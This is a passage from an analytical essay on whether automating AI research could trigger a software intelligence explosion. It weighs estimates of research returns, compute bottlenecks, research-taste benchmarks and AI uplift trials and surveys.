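In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses this literature to argue against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth of crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. Thorstad also cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity for Moore's law, and sees no sign that AI will be an exception.

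Diminishing returns are one of five reasons he gives for doubting that an explosion will happen, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. Together, the reasons are meant to put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude. His warning about extrapolation is sound. The world's population had been growing faster and faster when a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

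An online *Summary* of the paper adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes substantial when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. Research effort also compounds, because each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy example to show how these two effects compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers.

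| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find without limit in both rows. In the top row, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as much work as the last, while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. In the bottom row, the work needed rises by only half each time, so progress speeds up and the modelled efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Diminishing returns therefore make progress slow down over time only if each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice the work of the one before.

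Thorstad's examples don't establish that. Crop yields support his claim, with an r far below 1, but Moore's law has an r of 5, which is evidence against it. The drug figures can't be converted into an r, because a count of new drugs doesn't measure proportional improvement. His point about sustained growth is harder to answer, since an r above 1 today could fall below 1 after a few more doublings. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually reach zero at the physical limits of what software can get out of a chip. They see no reason for those limits to lie just above human level, and note that AI able to do all AI research will probably have used orders of magnitude more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. This suggests that software could still improve a lot, but doesn't show how hard those improvements would be to find.

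### Estimates from chess and other software

Judging whether AI software is more like corn or chips requires data on software. Erdil and colleagues estimated r in five fields. The intervals are at the 90 per cent level, and the one for chess follows from the published standard error of 0.15 if errors are normally distributed.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
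| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | About 19 months | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish is a leading chess engine whose code and development records are public. Its programmers test each proposed change on a platform called Fishtest, which records the number of tests completed each day, and they estimate how much each new version improves playing strength. They have also measured how much strength extra computing time adds, so Erdil and colleagues could convert each gain in strength into a gain in efficiency. The researchers compared 255 measurements of efficiency with the daily number of tests,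 which served as their measure of effort. Because both series fluctuate, they could estimate duplication and growing difficulty separately. The link between effort and progress was statistically significant (p = 0.004), unlike in the data for the US economy.

Chess also shows that dividing one growth rate by the other can give a misleading estimate of r. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and its testing 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. Division works only when progress is steady. At the fitted value, testing that grows 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent, so according to the fitted model, Stockfish's efficiency grew quickly at first and its growth was slowing.

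For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of efficiency growth, and they measured effort by counting authors in a publication database. They therefore had to start from a broad prior for r, from 0.03 to 37, and update it on a single data point. The resulting medians are mostly close to what simple division gives, which is 1.45 for vision. If division were as far off for vision as it was for chess, the true value would be about 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect an error of the same size, but one data point can't rule it out.

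Logic solvers, which search for a way to make a complicated formula true, are the only field whose whole interval lies above 1. However, the estimate of their rate of progress rests on little evidence. Erdil and colleagues combined the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to the chess data and calls them weak evidence against an explosion, if AI research is anything like work on chess engines. Chess is the closest match in one respect, because the Stockfish data measure the cost of running software, which is what the threshold of r = 1 applies to. The vision figure measures the cost of training, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much practice a system needs.

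Stockfish is a poor match for AI software in other respects. It is one program with one narrow task, so progress on it may run out sooner than progress on systems that can improve in many ways. Its largest jump came in 2020, when the programmers added a small neural network to judge positions, and a count of Fishtest runs leaves out the wider research that made such networks useful. People may also run more tests when the engine seems about to improve, which would distort the estimate in an unknown direction.

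### Why Eth and Davidson expect r to exceed 1

Eth and Davidson start from these estimates and ask what they leave out. They first estimate that software progress for language models doubles efficiency about every six months. This is a compromise between training efficiency, which doubles about every eight months, and the price of running a model, which halves about every four. They then compare the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers, relying mainly on the estimate that r is 1.4 for vision and on a preliminary finding by Epoch AI that r is at least as high for language models.

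As a check, Eth and Davidson look at algorithms in general. A survey of many kinds of algorithm found a median improvement of 28 per cent a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of programming jobs in the United States rose about 12-fold and the number of computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or very roughly 7 per cent a year. Dividing the rate of improvement by this growth rate gives an r of about 4, but Eth and Davidson warn readers to treat this estimate with particular caution.

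They then adjust r upward twice. Better training combines with other gains, such as post-training methods and ways of speeding up a model's reasoning, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures largely leave out, might double it again. Their best guess becomes 1 to 4, so they think r is probably above the threshold at present.

Both adjustments are judgements, and both change only the numerator of r. Post-training methods took people and chips to develop. If the effort spent on them grew faster than the researcher count used in the estimate, counting their gains but not that effort makes r too high.

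Eth and Davidson's last adjustment goes in the opposite direction, lowering their range to between 0.5 and 2. The historical estimates all come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, and each new scale of hardware may have brought a new supply of easy discoveries. That supply would stop if the stock of chips were fixed, which is the case that matters most to a software intelligence explosion. The threshold of 1 is in the middle of the new range on a logarithmic scale, so their best guess for this case is close to even odds. They call an explosion "at least decently likely" and say nobody can be confident either way.

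If r is below 1, progress would slow gradually. For example, if software efficiency doubles in the first month after AI takes over all AI research, and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Five doublings would still happen within ten months, improving software efficiency about 30-fold.

### Faults in the data and the model

Anson Ho, a co-author of the chess estimate, and Parker Whitfill have since argued that neither side should rely on figures like these. They first object to how effort is measured. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea owes much to work on computer vision. Adding all vision papers to the count would not help, because most have nothing to do with language models.

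Paper counts also say nothing about compute. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. In continuous yearly rates, compute grew by 1.3 and staff by 0.85, and about two-thirds of research spending went on compute. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1, or threefold a year. Hence

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Their calculation from paper counts had given an r above 1 for language models, higher than for vision or reinforcement learning. The choice between two defensible measures of effort is therefore enough to change the prediction from an intelligence explosion to slowing progress.

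The second measure, by contrast, is too narrow, because OpenAI also draws on outside research. Academic staff and budgets have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. How much academic work should count is unclear, because many ideas from small university experiments may not work at the scale of the largest models. For output, researchers have only an average rate of software progress, so they must assume the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

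Ho and Whitfill also object to the Jones model itself. Economists designed it for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of researchers might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, which is far outside the data the model has been fitted to. The model also sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. It predicts that an infinite number of excellent researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra effort can achieve. This version makes more sensible predictions but is harder to estimate.

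Most such models also treat better AI as more AI researchers, while people who worry about an explosion usually have smarter ones in mind. The true r could be higher than it looks if a small gain in intelligence is worth far more than a doubling in numbers, or lower if intelligence has grown much more slowly than efficiency, but nobody has measured either effect well.

### Correcting the rate of progress

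Two of the faults can be quantified, and they bias the estimated rate of progress in opposite directions. The threefold yearly gain in Ho and Whitfill's calculation covers mainly pre-training, and broader estimates are higher. But Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that about 63 per cent of the gain up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, appeared only because training runs got larger. The table keeps the OpenAI figures for effort and changes only the rate of progress.

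| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | r without the gains that depended on larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.74 |

Raising the estimate of software improvement from threefold a year to tenfold, Anson Ho's best guess, doubles r and takes it well above the threshold of 1. Removing the gains that came with scale brings r below 1 in every row of the table. Software would then have to improve about 23-fold a year for r to reach 1.

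The right-hand figure in the bottom row is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues studied network designs and the balance between model size and amount of training text, whereas the tenfold estimate also includes improvements in data and post-training, which may depend less on scale. If only a third of the tenfold gain came from larger runs, r would be about 1.3. A single figure for software progress therefore can't show whether r is above 1, because r depends just as much on the share of that progress that would remain with a fixed stock of chips.

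All these values also assume that labour and experiment compute grow together. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI multiplied labour while compute stayed fixed, and labour kept its one-third weight, their estimates would fall by a factor of three, which would put all of them below 1.

### The experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of the same historical records will add little, and they propose experiments instead. One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data by controlling which algorithms and which data go into each model. If data accounts for most of it, they would think an explosion less likely. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new training data is a small experiment of this kind.

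Another proposal is to give researchers computing budgets at random and count the useful innovations each group finds. Random allocation would separate the effect of compute from the effects of staff and data, which is hard to do with historical records because the laboratories with the most compute have usually also had the best-paid researchers and the most money for data. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well, the figures in the right-hand column of the table would be too low, and automated researchers could make a lot of progress without new chips.

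A further set of experiments would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can try most ideas in small, cheap runs and save the large runs for the few that succeed. These scaling tests are the most expensive of the experiments, because only a frontier training run can show whether an algorithm helps at that scale, and very few organisations can afford one. Ho and Whitfill don't expect any of these experiments to settle the debate, since the results of a good experiment can still be used in a bad theoretical model.

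## Would a shortage of compute hold back automated research?

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill ask how much faster AI would improve if a company had a million AI systems, each a better AI researcher than any human, but no more chips than it has today. A sceptic would say the gain would be modest and wouldn't last. Theory seldom shows which changes to a language model will help, so researchers have to train models and measure the results. A million researchers could think of a million experiments in a day but then have to wait months for the chips to run them.

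Tom Davidson, who rejects this argument, states it in full in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to the argument, automated researchers could at first get more out of their chips, for example by stopping hopeless runs early. Once they had removed the waste, progress would slow again, because each improvement would take more experiments to find than the last.

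### Where each shortage breaks the feedback

In this argument, "compute" means the compute used to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat shortages of inference, experiment and training compute separately, because each shortage weakens a different link between better AI and faster research.

Too little inference compute limits how many AI researchers a company can run, though better software eases this shortage. If compute for experiments is short, the researchers have plenty of ideas but can't find out which ones work. Too little training compute leaves them with proven algorithms but no new model that uses them. In a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson treat training time as a separate obstacle, because each generation could take months to train. Better software also shortens training. A tenfold rise in efficiency cuts a 100-day run to ten days if the new model is no more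 capable than the one the longer run would have produced.

Experiments use more compute than any other research task for which estimates exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Yet some models of automated research, including Tadepalli's, leave out experiment compute. A company that ran short of compute couldn't quickly add more, since a large data centre takes about two years to build.

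### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let E be experiment compute, L research labour (human or automated) and R the research effort they produce together:

R = [s·E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and s is compute's share of the research budget at the start, when E, L and R all equal 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^s · L^(1−s).

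Now let labour rise 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, and with equal shares R = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98. The table gives results for equal shares, which Davidson assumes, and for a compute share of two-thirds, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for OpenAI.

| Elasticity σ | Effort, compute share 1/2 | Effort, compute share 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
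| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 30 | 16 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by 100 less than doubles research effort, and another hundredfold increase would add only about 1 per cent. At an elasticity of 2, the first hundredfold increase multiplies effort by 16 or 30. If researchers duplicate each other's work, progress speeds up by less than these figures.

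When σ is below 1, effort cannot exceed s^(−σ/(1−σ)), however much labour is added. Davidson had heard that estimates of σ from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Researchers at Epoch AI used one of these estimates, 0.7 for American manufacturing, to argue that an acceleration driven by software would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

| Elasticity σ | Ceiling, compute share 1/2 | Ceiling, compute share 2/3 |
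|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

Davidson discusses only the middle column. The right-hand column is much less favourable to a fast takeoff. Two-thirds is the better-supported share for a company like OpenAI, though Ho and Whitfill had to guess at a range of 0.59 to 0.75.

The elasticity σ also changes the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, labour grows in step with software efficiency. When σ is above 1, labour eventually outweighs compute and the condition is still r > 1. When σ equals 1, research effort grows at only a fraction 1−s of labour's rate, where s is compute's share, so r must exceed 1/(1−s). That threshold is 2 with equal shares and 3 with a compute share of two-thirds, which restates Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut. When σ is below 1,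 effort levels off and progress then slows however high r is, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves, which few people believe.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself, whereas the figures used in earlier debate came from manufacturing. Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and compute prices from the cost of renting the chips each company probably used.

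Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per employee. How much more depends on how well compute can replace labour:

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the companies moved towards it so strongly that σ came out at 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the underlying data. At that value, researchers can replace compute easily, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an explosion.

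Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and not just compute. The number of such experiments that a company can run is

N = x · (research compute / training compute)

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale as from a full-sized one, x is 1,000. With N in place of E, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 allowing for data errors. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments.

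The result reverses because compute can become cheaper while experiments at a fixed fraction of frontier scale become more expensive. For example, if compute became ten times cheaper while frontier training runs grew 100-fold, an experiment at 1 per cent of frontier scale would cost ten times as much as before. In Whitfill and Wu's data, compute's share of research spending rose while the share spent on wages fell. If researchers need compute itself, the companies were shifting towards something that had become cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But if researchers need experiments that grow with frontier training runs, a larger share of spending was going to something that had become more expensive, as happens when buyers can't do without it.

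The research compute figures are the weakest part of the data. A news report had put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The estimates wouldn't change if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. The frontier estimate, which is near zero, could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio makes N, one of its two inputs, the same in every observation. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two sources may define training and experiments differently.

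The two versions still differed when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024, used only DeepMind's data, or started in 2020. The first version gave elasticities of 1.5 to 2.6, and the second gave values of zero or below. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the first version's estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe all their results as qualitatively similar, but this estimate is below 1 rather than above it, though only by about one standard error.

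Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The version based on raw compute has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate. Instead, the addition changed the result from compute and labour being substitutes to their being complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in a paper a year later. Similarly, the review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must.

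### The case that compute won't be a hard limit

Davidson argues that experiments are the input researchers need, and that software improvements reduce the compute each experiment takes. If models of a given ability take half as much compute to train, the same chips can run twice as many tests on them. Each gain in efficiency then gives automated research more of both inputs. In the production function, doubling E and L together doubles R whatever the elasticity, so the condition for acceleration is again r > 1. This is the strongest reply to the simple form of the bottleneck argument, which assumes that one essential input stays fixed.

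Better software doesn't resolve the compute shortage in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, because it makes the largest training run and the experiments more powerful by the same factor, so it cancels out of N. A company could avoid this by holding its frontier models at a fixed ability and continuing to make them cheaper, but this would give it more AI researchers without making them cleverer.

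Davidson gives two answers to the frontier objection. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller fractions of a company's compute, which in Whitfill and Wu's terms would raise x. Second, the largest training runs grew much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If those experiments were the limit on progress, algorithmic improvement should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that research needs scale, because larger training runs may themselves have kept progress going. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that they did, since most of the efficiency gain they traced appeared only as training runs grew.

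Davidson also expects good judgement to replace many trials. Able researchers can design more informative experiments, abandon failures sooner and find waste throughout the software. In one survey, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Estimates from manufacturing can't capture this, because they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better or faster. They also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, far less than it would in a software explosion.

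Estimates of the elasticity over longer periods tend to be closer to 1. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but later invent production methods that suit the larger workforce. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. He may be right, but he assumes that such methods exist for AI research, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

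Davidson finds a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers, and settles on an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. Davidson argues that within this range bottlenecks make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. With equal shares, however, the formula gives a sixfold rise in effort at the bottom of the range and a tenfold rise at the top when labour grows 100-fold. The figures are 10 and 32 when labour grows 1,000-fold, and 20 and 316 when it grows 100,000-fold. An elasticity of 0.83 would therefore allow a very noticeable acceleration, but bottlenecks would start to hold progress back well before Davidson suggests.

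Davidson cautiously estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

### What small experiments miss

Several of these replies depend on small experiments reliably predicting what works in large training runs. But an idea may help a small model and do nothing for a large one. Ho and Whitfill suspect this of many academic ideas, though they offer no data on how often it happens. An idea may also look useless in a small test but prove valuable at scale.

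Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable ideas belong to this second group. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted past advances in language models by whether their benefits appear at small scale, and tested some of them on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale, including a faster way of computing how tokens relate to one another, together cut training compute by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, did not reduce training compute at that size, though developers of much larger models later adopted it. Josephson estimates from the literature that the Transformer itself gives a gain of a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale, and suggests that advances of this kind may account for 99 per cent of the total gain.

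The sorting is rough because the team tested one size of model, relied on published accounts for the rest, and left out post-training, where experiments often use smaller models. The 99 per cent figure is a guess that rests almost entirely on the Transformer and its derivatives. A few rare discoveries have supplied most of the gain, so the record is weak evidence about what a very large number of capable researchers would find by searching at small scale.

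Josephson's example of DeepSeek can support either side. The company's final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A shortage of compute didn't stop DeepSeek from finding better algorithms. But its most helpful algorithms work best at scale, and it had thousands of times as much compute as any university experiment of the kind Josephson ran. Josephson adds that "small" is relative. A leading laboratory can test an idea on hundreds of H100 chips, a tiny part of its stock but enough to reveal many gains that a smaller test would miss.

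This also qualifies Davidson's historical argument. Companies may have managed with fewer near-frontier experiments because their mid-sized ones kept growing. With a fixed stock of chips, the mid-sized experiments would stop growing too.

### Getting more from each experiment

It is easier to test whether good judgement can replace trials. An agent with poor judgement gains little from extra compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a small trial in which OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on faster chips (H100s). The average score an automated reviewer gave the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers concluded that the agent was limited by its experiment design rather than its hardware.

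In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute good experiment design can save. They wrote eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and kept them private so that no model could have seen the answers. In each attempt, a person or a model decided what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments every time, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100.

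The human attempts came from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts tried each task, after paid reading time, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. They then ran 20 models six times on each task and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same score. A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours, when the expert took 40, has a multiplier of 2.

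The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Its final scores were only 14 per cent better than the experts', measured from a naive starting solution. Scores improve slowly late in an attempt, so a small lead can equal many hours of computing. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, but their final scores have shown no similar acceleration.

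*TasteVal* includes a comparison that bears on the elasticity of substitution. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at different levels of reasoning effort on the same 40-hour budget. Its multiplier was 0.58 at the low setting, 0.97 at the medium one and 1.29 at the highest. Longer thinking between experiments raised its efficiency by a further factor of 1.38, at 53 per cent more cost, although the interval for that last step includes no gain. So extra thinking, which uses inference compute, can replace some experiments. The models have also become better at predicting results, which can make an experiment unnecessary. On 1,173 past experiments, they had closed half the gap between guessing that the next score would match the last one and the best prediction that random variation allows.

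The tasks suit models better than frontier research does, because each has a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see the scoring, so the lower figure understates the model's performance relative to theirs. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the experts' solutions.

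*TasteVal* also gives researchers the problem to work on, and choosing a problem may be harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers.

In the production function, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times as much experiment compute. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal shares, it would raise the ceiling from 2 times today's effort to 4.6 times, if today's researchers are as good as the best experts in the study. There would still be a ceiling, but it would rise whenever the models' judgement improved. This seriously weakens the claim that a fixed stock of chips must mean a fixed supply of useful results.

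*TasteVal* is much weaker evidence against the claim that researchers need experiments near frontier scale. Every experiment ran on a single chip, and the score depended only on how well the solution worked at that size. A model could therefore score well with improvements that would disappear in a run on 100,000 chips. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how many experiments a good researcher can do without, but the claim about frontier scale depends on x, how well a small experiment predicts the results of a large one. If x stays fixed while frontier runs grow more powerful, better judgement can get more out of a limited supply of experiments, but judgement has to keep improving for progress to keep accelerating.

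## How much does AI already add to AI research?

In *TasteVal*, the best AI model planned experiments more efficiently than experts did, but only on small tasks that the testers had chosen. AI adds to optimisation power only if the companies that build it do more or better research with it than their staff would have done without it. The usual measure is uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a person's output. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same people would have done in the same month without the tools. The best substitute is a randomised trial, which randomises when people may use AI.

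### Trials with and without AI

METR (2026) has run two such trials with experienced developers of open-source software. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although they believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

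The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial needed 18 per cent less time, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 newcomers needed 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. These estimates correspond to speed-ups of 1.22 and 1.04, but both intervals include no effect.

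METR doubts these results and thinks they are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users didn't take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding problems that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit developers who disliked the conditions.

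Other problems affected the measurements. Some developers let an AI agent work on one task while they did another, and couldn't say how long either had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If developers gave up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finished would make work without AI look quicker than it was. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

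METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids several of these problems. All participants had the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, so they couldn't hold back the jobs best suited to AI. They also didn't have to work without AI, because METR randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

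This is the most relevant trial so far, because speeding up a fine-tuning script is AI research work. But it compares two AI models, so it can't show how much either one adds to what a person could do alone. It also covers only one task, whose result anyone can check by timing the script, and AI is best at that kind of work. Finally, it counts only the hours when a person was active and excludes the time an agent spent working alone.

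### What workers report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can reach people inside AI companies, but respondents have to imagine working without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

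AI can increase the speed of work more than its value because it changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project hardly needed the dashboard, the research barely benefits. Value is therefore closer to what matters for a takeoff, but it is harder to estimate. Two of METR's questions about value should have received matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably.

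Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down during the period covered by the first estimate. The trial studied a different group and measured time rather than value, but its result is still a reason to discount all three estimates. METR's staff, who know the trial best, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

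The sample is another weakness, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. The median respondent would have given up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, so respondents seem to value them. But METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit of an employee's extra output goes to the employer.

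The highest well-known figure comes from Anthropic, which polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the question concerned the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the unnecessary work, such as extra dashboards, that people do only because they have AI. The company finds the answer plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

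### Shares of code and shares of work

Companies also publish records of what their AI systems do. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026).

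The share of code written by Claude can't measure speed, because it can't exceed 100 per cent however fast the work becomes. It is also hard to reconcile with the growth in output. If output per engineer had grown 45-fold and people still wrote a tenth of it, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as in 2024, which nobody at Anthropic describes. For the amount of handwritten code to have stayed the same, Claude's share would have to be about 98 per cent.

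Counting lines has the opposite problem, because the number can rise without limit while the research hardly changes. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same task, or write programs that nobody would have bothered to write. Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

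Anthropic's most ambitious estimate covers research as well as code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and these ratings may be too generous or may not fully reflect how much a supervisor contributed.

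Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, it does not measure the rate of progress. Suppose the work Claude now leads used to take 26 per cent of the staff's time and now takes none. The staff could then do 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much as before. If supervision still takes time, the gain is smaller. If much of Claude's work is on projects nobody would otherwise have started, the gain depends on how useful those projects are, which the percentage doesn't measure.

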